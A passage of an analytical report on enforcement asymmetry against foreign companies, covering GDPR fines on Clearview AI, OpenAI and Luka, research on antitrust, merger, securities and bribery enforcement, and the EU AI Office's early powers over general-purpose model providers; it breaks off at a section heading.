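Suppose a company is fined €1.2 billion, would pay after six years, and has a cost of capital of 8% and a one-in-four chance of annulment. Its expected loss in present value, L, is about €567 million, or 47% of the fine. This assumes that the fine accrues no interest, and the one-in-four chance is only an illustration. A company with no assets in Europe that refuses to pay loses nothing.

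Courts can annul fines. In March 2026, after nearly five years of litigation, Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon that had been one of the largest ever. The judges confirmed most of the breaches they examined but found that the regulator had skipped two legally required analyses, PPC Land (2026) reported. The regulator must now carry out those analyses, so Amazon could still be fined, and its European headquarters remains within the regulator's reach.

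### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a company based in New York, owes its fines in a different sense. It uses automated crawlers to copy pictures of faces from the public internet, and by October 2025 it had more than 60 billion images, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. The software turns each face into a string of numbers. When a police officer uploads a photo, Clearview returns the most similar faces in its database, with links to the pages they came from. Among AI developers, its closest equivalent is an absent developer, although the Europeans concerned appear in its database and do not use its product.

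In May 2021, noyb, the British charity Privacy International and two other groups complained to regulators in five countries. The marketing news site PPC Land lists what followed in those countries and in the Netherlands.

| Country | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | more than £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €100,000 for each day of delay after two months |
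| Austria | May 2023 | No fine, but an order to delete the complainant's data |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to about €5 million for continued breaches |

Clearview had paid nothing toward its European data protection fines by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia. The company never appointed the European representative that the GDPR requires. It did not answer when the French regulator told it to stop, and it did not attend the French hearing. Its chief legal officer said that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and was therefore not subject to the GDPR.

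Greece and Italy had trouble even notifying Clearview of their decisions. Greece sent its decision through its foreign ministry to its consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address. An internal consular document from September 2024 recorded that "no representative showed up to receive it". Italy also tried its consulate and got no reply. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that Italian government lawyers then recommended hiring an American law firm, and that by April 2025 the regulator was asking the US Federal Trade Commission for help. Guido Scorza, one of the regulator's commissioners, hoped an American judge might order Clearview to cooperate once it had been properly notified. That looks optimistic, since American courts do not enforce foreign fines.

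The Greek tax authority, which would normally collect the fine, could not begin because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. Greek officials told Solomon that they had expected this. They had considered a formal reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight, which one official called a "strategy of name and shame".

Clearview's expected sanction, p × L, had a p close to 1 and an L close to zero. Five regulators fined the company despite having little hope of making it pay, which counts against the claim that regulators leave distant companies alone. But privacy groups had prepared the complaints and nobody defended the company in the EU, so the cases probably cost far less than contested ones. They are also weak evidence about ordinary distant companies, few of which collect the faces of millions of people and attract coordinated complaints.

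Complying would also have cost Clearview a great deal. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company could not tell from a public photo whether someone lived in France, so it could not delete only French residents' data. Even a fine it had to pay might not deter a company whose whole product depends on the breach.

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has fought a fine through the courts. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, had no jurisdiction over a service for foreign police and governments. In October 2025 a higher court, the Upper Tribunal, reversed that ruling. It upheld three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

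The judges treated Clearview's own work as separate from its clients' work, so the clients' status as foreign authorities did not protect it. They also held that gathering, sorting and storing such revealing data counts as monitoring people's behaviour, even if nobody at Clearview looks at it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the regulator's barrister compared this to a camera in a hotel lobby, which monitors the guests even when no one is watching the screen. The firm thinks the same reasoning may cover foreign AI developers that scrape personal data from the web for training. If so, British data protection law could bind many developers with no British product or office, but the ICO would have no more power to collect fines from them than before.

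Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. It turns on three questions, as set out by Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, who relied on the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the regulator:

- whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain;
- if not, whether its work "relates to" monitoring by its clients;
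- whether work for foreign states falls outside the law altogether.

If the judges answer yes to the first question, Clearview loses, because it does not claim immunity for its own activities. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

If the regulator won, the case would return to the lower tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law. Only after that decision would the ICO face the collection problem that Greece met in 2022. Clearview also argued that an order to delete its data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. That may be true if it obeyed, but it has carried on for years despite similar orders from Italy, Greece and France.

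The British case also shows how expensive it can be to pursue a foreign company that contests enforcement. Six barristers from a single London chambers took part in the October hearing (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). Slaughter and May found it unsurprising that the ICO had since tried to avoid such long appeals by settling, citing the examples of Advanced and Capita, both British companies.

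Regulators and campaigners have meanwhile looked for people who are easier to reach than the company. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austria, like some other countries, treats some data protection breaches as crimes, and its prosecutors can use EU-wide criminal procedures that privacy regulators cannot. Max Schrems, noyb's honorary chairman, said that cross-border criminal procedures are used even for stolen bikes. Executives would risk arrest mainly if they travelled to Europe. No charges appear to have followed.

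The Dutch regulator has been investigating whether it can hold Clearview's directors personally liable. It has also warned Dutch organisations to expect heavy fines if they use the service. The warning may keep European customers away, but Clearview says it has none in the EU, and it can keep copying photos of Europeans' faces without them.

Clearview's most serious legal trouble is probably in the United States, where courts can seize its assets. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reported that a federal appeals court threw out a proposed settlement with people whose photos the company used, calling its benefits "meager". But the US government has little reason to help Europe shut Clearview down, because it is also a customer. According to Solomon, the company has a reported $9 million in federal contracts, and the immigration enforcement agency is among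 its main clients.

### Italy's fines on OpenAI and Luka

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, has issued the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of ChatGPT. It temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had not given users enough information, had no age checks and had not notified the regulator of a data breach. It also made OpenAI pay for a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

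OpenAI appealed to the civil court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million. OpenAI provided the guarantee, so the Garante would have had no trouble collecting the money if it had won.

It lost on a point unrelated to ChatGPT's conduct. When OpenAI launched the chatbot in November 2022, it had no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop shop did not apply and every national regulator could act. OpenAI then set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator formally recognised on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had sent OpenAI its charges. The Garante forwarded to Dublin the breaches it thought were ongoing and kept those it considered finished.

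In March 2026 Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the whole file should have gone to Ireland. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its European base during a case, the case moves to the regulator there, unless another regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion covers only continuing breaches. The judge disagreed because the opinion applies "mainly" to continuing breaches, so it can cover others, and because a court should not have to study the facts of a breach to know which regulator is in charge. Other authorities with cases against OpenAI had already sent their files to Dublin.

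Lawyers disagree about what happens to the alleged breaches now. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) says that the file "merely changes hands" and that the Irish regulator will presumably deal with it. *Establish, Then Escape*, an analysis by scholars at a French research programme on AI regulation, doubts that Ireland can, because the regulator's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If the scholars are right, no regulator can punish what OpenAI did before that establishment existed.

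DeepSeek is another example. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately because it has no European base. If it opened one and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every authority would lose the case it had built, and perhaps no authority could pursue breaches that had already ended.

That would be a clear enforcement asymmetry in favour of foreign companies. An Italian developer that had launched the same chatbot in the same way would have had a responsible regulator from the start, and could not have opened a European base halfway through because it would already have had one. But the rule remains unsettled. The Rome judgment comes from a single first-instance judge, who split the legal costs because the question was new, and the EU's Court of Justice has not decided the point.

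The Garante's second AI fine went to Luka, the American company behind Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. The regulator opened the case itself after press reports and blocked the app in February 2023. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. According to Garante privacy's *AI*, the press release announcing the fine, Luka had identified no legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages although it claimed to exclude minors. The age checks it added later were still deficient. Luka challenged the fine in court, which does not appear to have ruled.

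Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that European regulators have achieved more against generative AI than the near absence of surviving fines suggests. After the Italian ban, for example, OpenAI added an age check and new privacy controls. In 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, and Meta resumed with stronger safeguards. The same regulator took X to the Irish High Court, and X agreed to stop using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok.

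All of these companies wanted to keep their European users, and both Irish cases concerned companies with their European headquarters in Ireland. This fits the argument that foreign companies with much to lose comply without a fine. It also means that fines understate what regulators do to large foreign developers, while small cases, such as a bar owner with a camera, are more likely to appear in the statistics.

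### Fines by kind of company

No published study seems to sort GDPR fines by the four kinds of developer, but these cases allow a rough comparison.

| Kind of company | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 22 Irish fines, €3.3 million | 79% of the money collected |
| Established foreign | 13 Irish fines, €4.03 billion | 0.4% collected, the rest under appeal |
| Remote seller | Italy's fines on OpenAI (a remote seller at ChatGPT's launch) and Luka, €20 million | One annulled, one challenged in court |
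| Absent | Five fines on Clearview, roughly €100 million | No payment reported |

The groups are very unequal. The last two rows contain three companies, all of which were famous before anyone fined them, and none of the organisations behind the 22 Irish fines resembles an AI developer. Fourteen of those fines went to public bodies, such as universities, county councils and the child protection agency. The table is therefore fair evidence of what happens after a fine, but it provides little evidence of who gets fined.

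Published fines are also an incomplete record. Some countries treat publication as a separate punishment, so their regulators do not announce every decision, and CMS believes the true number of cases is significantly higher than its own count. Spain's first place may partly reflect its habit of publishing decisions. According to PPC Land, only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

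### The unknown breach rate

A complete list of fines still would not show whether regulators treat the two groups equally. Let N be the number of companies in a group, b the share of them that break the rule, and p the chance that a regulator fines one that does. The number of fines is then

fines = N × b × p

Enforcement asymmetry concerns p. The public record gives the fines, and company registers might give N, but b is unknown.

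Suppose 1,000 local companies and 50 foreign ones offer AI products in a country. The regulator fines 20 of the local companies, or 2%, and five of the foreign ones, or 10%. Foreign companies are fined at five times the local rate, a gap that could arise in three very different situations.

| Share of local companies in breach | Share of foreign companies in breach | Chance of a fine for a local offender | Chance of a fine for a foreign offender |
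|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 12.5% |

In the top row, the regulator is much harsher on foreign offenders than on local ones. In the middle row it treats both alike, and in the bottom row it is more lenient toward foreign offenders. The list of fines is consistent with all three.

No measured breach rates show whether foreign companies break data protection rules more or less often than local ones, and there are arguments for both. If distance weakens deterrence, as studies of American companies near and far from SEC offices suggest, companies abroad should break the rules more often, and a higher rate of fines on them would be fair. If large companies have better lawyers and more to lose, the big foreign groups may break the rules less often than local companies, and the huge Irish fines would then be a sign of harsher enforcement.

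The number of complaints is not a reliable measure of the number of breaches, because people complain about companies they have heard of. Counting companies also misses the scale of a breach. In the statistics, a fine for an unlawful practice at Meta that can affect most adults in Europe counts the same as a fine for a badly placed camera that affects one street.

Regulators could estimate the breach rate b by inspecting companies at random and recording how many broke a given rule. The members of the EDPB might be able to do this through their joint reviews, which examine one GDPR duty each year (the right to have data erased in 2025 and transparency in 2026). They would have to choose the companies at random, publish the findings by home state, and find some way to inspect companies that do not answer letters.

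## What antitrust, securities and bribery enforcement show

Researchers who study antitrust, securities and bribery law also do not know how many companies break the rules, but they have worked on the problem longer than data protection researchers have, and some have found ways to work around it. Their results differ by field. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rarely pursues foreign companies listed on American exchanges, while US prosecutors impose much larger criminal fines on foreign companies than on American ones. The European Commission, which Washington accuses of protectionism, is less likely to fine American members of a cartel than European ones.

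### Cartels

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly fix prices or divide up customers. Cremieux and Snyder (2016), in *Enforcement of Anticollusion Laws against Domestic and Foreign Firms*, studied 938 fines that the EU and the United States imposed on cartel members over 21 years. They compared only companies that sold the product in both places, in cases where at least one authority had acted. Such a company probably overcharged customers in both places, so a neutral authority should be about as likely to fine it wherever it is based. This comparison avoids much of the problem of not knowing how often companies break the law, though it misses any cartel that both authorities overlooked.

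Cremieux and Snyder found that the EU was more likely to fine companies from Europe and the rest of the world than American ones, but the size of its fines did not differ significantly between the groups. The United States was no more likely to fine European companies than its own, but it disproportionately targeted companies from the rest of the world. It also imposed significantly higher fines on foreign companies, European or not, than on American ones.

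The results depend heavily on which companies are compared. *Comments on “Global Antitrust Enforcement”* (Montero, 2009) criticised an early draft of the same research by reworking its counts.

| Who imposed the fine | American companies | European companies | Companies from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89 | 38 | 43 |
| European Union | 24 | 360 | 65 |
| Both | 5 | 21 | 20 |

The EU fined 55% of the European companies that the United States had fined (21 of 38), but only 6% of the American ones (5 of 89). This gap may not reflect leniency towards Americans because, as Montero pointed out, many of the 89 may have been purely local businesses, such as railroads in the Midwest, that the EU had no reason to pursue. If only five of them did business in Europe, the EU fined every American company it could have. The comparison therefore needs the published version's restriction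 to products sold in both places.

The results also changed between versions. According to *International Enforcement in a Global Economy*, from Analysis Group, the consultancy that Cremieux runs, an earlier version found that the United States was less likely to fine foreign companies than domestic ones but fined them more heavily when it did. The published article kept the finding on heavier fines but not the one on likelihood. The earlier version also found that the EU imposed larger fines on European companies, but that difference is not significant in the published article.

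Cremieux and Snyder gave three reasons why the EU and the United States do not target each other's companies: their cartel laws are similar, they trade heavily, and each often brings cases against the other's companies. They warned against applying their findings to countries where these conditions are missing. In AI, the United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the first condition is missing. Chinese developers would belong to the "rest of the world" group, which both authorities were more likely to fine.

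Smaller antitrust authorities seem to concentrate on domestic companies. The draft that Montero discussed reported that Chile, Japan and South Korea fined almost only domestic companies. Montero doubted that this showed a preference, because many foreign companies in Chile work in mining, farming or regulated utilities, not in the shops and pharmacies where cartels are a concern. Chile had also imposed substantial fines on foreign oxygen suppliers. But Chile, unlike New Zealand, did not seem to react to an air cargo cartel that included British Airways, Air France-KLM and its own LAN Chile.

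PYMNTS's *Principles of Antitrust Policy Enforcement and Lessons from the Korean Experience* recounts the South Korean authority's cases against Microsoft in 2006 and Intel in 2008, and its later cases against Qualcomm and Siemens. Counting companies can make Korea's enforcement look focused on domestic firms, while adding up penalties, as ITIF did, can make it look biased against American ones.

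Regulators can also take a long time to bring cases against foreign companies. The United States has had an antitrust law since 1890, but it first imposed criminal fines on international cartels in the late 1980s, according to Competition Policy International. By the 2000s foreign companies were a major target. Connor (2011) found that the US Justice Department fined more foreign companies than the European Commission did, although the Commission fined nearly three times as many companies overall. The first few years of AI enforcement may therefore be a poor guide to how regulators will treat foreign developers later.

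### Mergers

Merger control allows a better test because large companies must notify the European Commission of their deals before completing them, so researchers know about every deal it examined, including those it approved. By June 2011 the Commission had prohibited 21 of the more than 4,700 mergers proposed to it. One was General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, which the US authorities had approved and which Americans still cite as proof of protectionism.

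*Is European M&A Regulation Protectionist?* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2007) uses share prices to test for protectionism. If investors expect a merger to create a monopoly, rivals' shares should rise, because the whole industry will be able to charge more. If they expect the merged company to be a tougher competitor, rivals' shares should fall, and a regulator who cares about consumers should leave the deal alone. A protectionist regulator would oppose such a deal when the buyer is foreign and the rivals whose shares fall are European.

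They tested this on 290 deals from 1990 to 2000, 104 of them with buyers from outside the EU. For each deal, they measured how European rivals' shares moved relative to the market over the 11 days around the announcement. They then estimated the chance that the Commission would demand changes or open an in-depth investigation, as it did in 55 cases.

When the buyer was European, the Commission was more likely to intervene if rivals' shares had risen, as it should be. When the buyer was foreign, the relationship was slightly reversed. Suppose a deal has the sample's average 19% chance of intervention, and European rivals' shares fall by 5%. By a rough calculation from the estimates, the chance drops to about 15% if the buyer is European but rises to about 20% if the buyer is foreign.

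The evidence for this difference was fairly weak (p = 0.08). A pattern this strong would arise by chance about one time in twelve. An earlier draft, *European M&A Regulation is Protectionist*, called the findings "unambiguous", but the published article raised only a "suspicion" of protectionism.

The pattern then disappeared. Aktas, de Bodt and colleagues (2011), in *Market reactions to European merger regulation*, added 184 deals from 2001 to 2007 and found no sign that the Commission was protecting European rivals from foreign buyers. The change seems to have begun around 2002, when an EU court annulled three of the Commission's prohibitions and criticised its economic analysis. The later sample covers only 9% of the deals notified in those years, because the method requires both buyer and target to be publicly listed. Aktas and colleagues also suggested that protectionism might have moved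 from the Commission to national governments.

*Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, 2018) examined all of the more than 5,000 deals notified to the European Commission between 1990 and 2014. It compared deals of similar size in dozens of regressions with different controls. None showed that the Commission was more likely to challenge a deal when a foreign company was buying a European one, and some showed that it was slightly less likely to.

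The two groups of researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because they asked different questions. Bradford and colleagues asked whether the Commission challenges foreign buyers more often on average, and Aktas and colleagues also found no significant difference there, even in the 1990s. Aktas and colleagues suspected unfair treatment only of foreign buyers who threatened European rivals, which an average could hide if the Commission was easier on other foreign buyers. The periods also differ. Commission statistics reproduced by Montero show about 1,500 notifications up to the end of 2000, so roughly 70% of the deals Bradford and colleagues studied came after the years that had raised the suspicion.

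Neither study counts companies that gave up on a deal because they expected Brussels to block it. The frequency of intervention also doesn't show how much it costs. *Market response to European regulation of business combinations* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2004) found that investors expected the Commission's interventions to cost foreign buyers far more than European ones. In terms of the expected sanction, p × L, the probability p was about the same for both groups, but the loss L was larger for foreign buyers.

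In ProMarket, Bradford and colleagues hesitated to extend their result to the Commission's other competition cases. Researchers have a full list of the mergers that companies notify, but not of the abuses of dominance the Commission might have pursued. The recent fines on Apple, Meta and Google under the Digital Markets Act are no easier to test, because there is no European group to compare them with. Every gatekeeper under that law belongs to an American or Chinese group, even Booking, which runs its platform from Amsterdam.

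Merger policy may also be changing. In 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines more favourable to mergers that create scale, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines*. Researchers will need to check whether foreign buyers benefit as much as European ones.

### Foreign companies on American stock exchanges

Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States put themselves within the SEC's reach. A popular explanation is that companies from countries with weak investor protection choose to submit to strict American law because investors then trust them more and pay more for their shares. Consistent with this, foreign companies listed on major American exchanges between 1990 and 2001 were worth 17.5% more on average than comparable companies that were not. But this explanation assumes that the SEC enforces the law against foreign companies.

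Jordan Siegel (2005) found little sign that the SEC enforced securities law against foreign companies. As Shnitser recounts, Siegel searched the SEC's announcements and interviewed 116 lawyers who represented investors. Between January 1995 and June 2002, the SEC took legal action against only 13 foreign companies listed in the United States. None came from Mexico, South Korea, Brazil or Russia, although insiders in those countries were widely taking company assets. Siegel used press reports and Mexican prosecutions to confirm wrongdoing at several Mexican companies that the SEC had not acted against. This evidence is unusually good because Siegel started with offenders and then checked what the SEC did. Its main weakness is that Siegel did not compare the SEC's enforcement against foreign companies with its enforcement against American ones.

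*A Free Pass for Foreign Firms?* (Shnitser, 2010) compares the SEC's enforcement against foreign and American companies. Shnitser searched the SEC's records for cases against the 2,476 foreign companies on its lists for 2000 to 2008, their subsidiaries or their employees, and found 86. She also read all 1,455 cases the SEC brought over misleading accounts and disclosures in those years. She concluded that the SEC was more forgiving towards foreign companies than towards American ones.

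Her figures allow a rough check. In an average year, about 1,200 foreign companies were on the SEC's lists, or about 10% of the roughly 12,000 companies that an SEC official gave as the total. They accounted for about 70 of the 1,834 cases over misleading disclosures or missing reports, or 4%. If foreign and American companies broke the rules equally often, the SEC was less than half as likely to pursue a foreign offender.

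There is little reason to think that foreign companies behaved better. Shnitser notes that they more often have a controlling shareholder, who can more easily take money from other shareholders. But part of the gap may reflect looser rules for foreign companies rather than weaker enforcement of the same rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How “Foreign Private Issuer” Loopholes Leave U.S. Investors Exposed* (2026) explains that the SEC exempts many of them from quarterly reports and from the duty to announce important events quickly.

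The cases the SEC did bring fit the theory that regulators choose easy or high-profile cases. Companies on the New York Stock Exchange made up 35% of foreign listings but 55% of the cases. Of the 25 cases against smaller companies traded outside the exchanges, 20 were simple proceedings over missing reports. Dutch companies made up 3% of foreign listings and 16% of the cases, but at least ten of the 14 Dutch cases came from a single scandal at the supermarket group Royal Ahold.

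Later research reached similar conclusions. In 2010 the US Supreme Court limited investors' ability to sue foreign companies for fraud, making public enforcement more important. Guseva's *The SEC and International Corporations* (2017) examined every SEC case against a foreign company in the five years before and after that ruling and found that the agency was still lenient. *Friends in High Places* (2022), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also reports that the SEC acts much less often against foreign companies than against American ones. In the summary *The SEC and Foreign Private Issuers* (2018), Guseva nevertheless advised against more enforcement, because one country cannot set the right penalty for companies that operate under the laws of many. She preferred better cooperation with the companies and cheaper monitoring.

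Kedia and Rajgopal found that distance within the United States had only a small effect on which cases the SEC chose. The enforcement gap between American and foreign companies seems much larger, as expected if borders add legal obstacles on top of travel costs.

### Bribery and other corporate crime

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids American companies, and foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, to bribe foreign officials. In criminal cases of this kind, foreign companies seem to be punished much more heavily than American ones.

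*Globalized Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2011) studied foreign companies convicted in the United States, using data from the US Sentencing Commission and a separate collection of published cases. The convicted companies tended to be large and publicly traded. They usually paid higher fines and had to plead guilty, whereas prosecutors often let other companies settle before any charge. Garrett later extended the data to more than 2,250 convictions and settlements from 2001 to 2012. The average fine was $35 million for foreign companies and $4.7 million for American ones, according to the University of Virginia, where Garrett taught.

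That is a ratio of more than seven to one, but the crimes being compared are not similar. The American group includes many small companies that prosecutors would never pursue abroad, so company size must explain part of the difference.

Choi and Davis (2014), in *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, tried to separate the effect of case size from that of nationality in bribery cases that ended between 2004 and 2011. Sanctions rose with the size of the bribe, the profit it earned and the amount of business it affected. They were also higher when the parent company was foreign, and when foreign regulators took part. Case size therefore does not seem to explain the whole difference in sanctions between foreign and American companies. But the sample had only 53 cases against American companies and 25 against foreign ones, so a few very large cases could affect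 the result.

The link between foreign regulators' involvement and bigger penalties may exist because home-state cooperation produces better evidence, or simply because the biggest scandals attract regulators from several countries. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but they count against the idea that American prosecutors punish foreign companies most harshly when their home states refuse to help.

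In 2019 a report commissioned by the French government accused the United States of using its foreign bribery law as a weapon against European companies. But in February 2025 President Trump complained in an executive order that the law was hurting American companies. *FCPA Enforcement* (Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two accounts in an analysis of 82 criminal cases from April 2016 to January 2025.

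The most specific claim of bias is disputed. Cohen and Li (2023), in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, reported that the chance of a bribery case against a foreign company located in a US senator's state rises by more than 200% before an election. They found no similar rise for American companies with comparable foreign business. But Stephenson (2022), in *Do Individual US Senators Manipulate the Timing of FCPA Enforcement Actions?*, examined an earlier version of the paper and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim. If the claim is right, it is evidence that foreign companies are convenient political targets, but it is too contested to rely on heavily.

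### Confessions, cooperation and extradition

American prosecutors could collect large sums from foreign companies partly because other people brought them evidence. In cartel cases, this evidence often comes from members of the cartel. Many countries have leniency programmes, which offer immunity or a smaller fine to a member that confesses and helps convict the others.

Suppose a foreign cartel member faces a €50 million fine and thinks there is a 10% chance that regulators will discover the cartel on their own. Its expected loss is €5 million, so it may keep quiet. If it also thinks there is a 40% chance that another member will confess first, the chance of a fine rises to 46% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) and the expected loss to €23 million. Confessing first in return for immunity now looks attractive. If the firm does so, the regulator gets documents from abroad without having to search a foreign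 office.

A leniency programme works only if the company has assets or sales that the regulator can reach. Leniency can therefore solve the problem of finding evidence but not of collecting a fine.

Leniency would be harder to use in AI safety law because it depends on accomplices who might report one another, and a developer that skips a required test or hides an incident usually acts alone. Its employees may report it, but they cannot obtain a reduced fine for the company. A discount for self-reporting might still help, but only if the developer already thinks the regulator is likely to find out.

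Governments also help one another more in some fields than in others. Garrett found that treaties and cooperation agreements had made prosecutions of foreign companies easier. Silvers reports in *The Valuation Impact of SEC Enforcement Actions on Nontarget Foreign Firms* that the SEC signed information-sharing agreements with foreign authorities around the time of its first wave of cases against foreign companies. Shnitser suspected that cases against Canadian, Dutch and Swiss companies were more attractive because those countries have active regulators with rules like America's. A home state with the same rule has a reason to help, since it may want to punish the same conduct.

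Shared law matters even more for extradition. Most rich countries have made foreign bribery a crime under an OECD convention, so an executive accused of it has to worry about travelling. Price fixing, by contrast, is a crime in the United States but only an administrative offence in many European countries.

| Field | How cases come to light | Help from the home state | Executives at risk of extradition |
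|---|---|---|---|
| EU merger control | Companies must notify deals | Rarely needed | No |
| Cartels | Often through a member's confession | Common between the EU and the US | Only where price-fixing is a crime |
| Foreign companies listed in the US | Public accounts, press, investors | Information-sharing agreements | For serious fraud |
| Foreign bribery | Companies, witnesses, foreign authorities | Treaties and joint investigations | Yes |
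| General-purpose models under the EU AI Act | Developers' documents, complaints, outside tests | No dedicated treaty | No |

### Fewer cases and larger fines

None of these studies firmly establishes, in any single field, that regulators pursue foreign companies less often but punish them more heavily. The evidence for less frequent enforcement comes mainly from the SEC, and the evidence for heavier fines comes mainly from US prosecutors. An earlier version of Cremieux and Snyder's paper found both patterns in American cartel enforcement, but only the finding of heavier fines remained in the published version.

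The rule is still plausible, and it does not require prejudice. Suppose a country has ten local and ten foreign offenders. In each group, the harm ranges from 1 to 10 units, and the regulator fines every offender it pursues €1 million per unit. Because foreign cases cost more, the regulator pursues local offenders who cause at least 2 units of harm, but foreign offenders only if they cause at least 6.

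| | Local offenders | Foreign offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Number fined | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average fine | €6 million | €8 million |
| Expected fine per offender | €5.4 million | €4 million |

Every fine follows the same scale and a foreign offender expects to lose less, but the fines alone make the regulator look a third harsher on foreigners. Garrett's sevenfold gap is far wider, but real crimes vary in size by much more than the range of 1 to 10 used here. Selection of this kind could explain much of that gap, though probably not the part that Choi and Davis still found after accounting for the size of the bribe.

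The securities studies seem the closest match for AI safety law. Under both securities law and AI safety law, a company has to document what it does and tell the truth about it, and offenders usually act on their own. The studies suggest that a regulator will leave many foreign offenders alone even when it could reach them. But the SEC had about ten American companies for every foreign one, while the European Commission has almost no local frontier developers to pursue instead.

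Merger control is the closest institutional match for AI Act enforcement, because the Commission runs both and the companies involved are large. Developers must also notify the Commission of models above the AI Act's computing threshold, which could give researchers a list of cases similar to the one merger notifications provide. Judging by the merger evidence, the Commission is unlikely to be systematically biased against foreign developers. Bribery enforcement is a poorer guide, since it relies on criminal law and treaties that AI regulators do not have.

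All the foreign companies in these studies had some tie to the jurisdiction, such as a share listing, a European merger or sales to local customers. The findings are therefore relevant to foreign developers that regulators can reach, such as Google in Europe, but provide almost no evidence about a developer that publishes open weights from abroad.

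## How AI safety laws have been enforced so far

AI regulators have a very limited enforcement record so far. As of 6 December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined anyone under a law on the safety of general-purpose or frontier models. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, South Korea has suspended its fines, California's law has applied for less than a year, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

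Researchers can therefore study little except which developers regulators choose to question. That choice affects the probability, p, in the expected sanction, p × L, but the size of the loss, L, can only be guessed because no developer has yet lost money or market access under an AI safety law.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Until August 2026 the EU depended on developers to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how the Commission could do little more than welcome OpenAI's offer of access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Since 2 August the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had enforcement powers that depend on the developer to varying degrees. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out these powers.

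| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | What it needs for this to work |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | An answer from the provider or its authorised representative |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | Access to the model, unless its weights are public |
| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A provider that wants to stay in the EU market, or others who distribute its model there |
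| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Assets within reach, or a market the provider wants to keep |

A request under Article 91 must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The experts can ask for source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Before the Commission orders a measure under Article 93, it normally holds talks in which the provider can make commitments, and it can declare these binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or for giving incomplete answers.

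Open-weight models are the easiest for the Commission to evaluate, because it can download one from Moonshot or DeepSeek and test it without the developer's cooperation. By contrast, it needs Anthropic's help to examine Claude more closely than a paying customer could. But if an open-weight model does badly in the tests, the Commission has little to threaten its developer with, so testing is the most effective power it has over developers with no presence in the EU.

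Draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This could matter for developers that are out of reach today, because a company with no European business in 2026 may have a good deal to lose there by 2034.

The Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they put them on the EU market before August 2025. This applies to DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and to many American models of the same age.

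### The requests of August 2026

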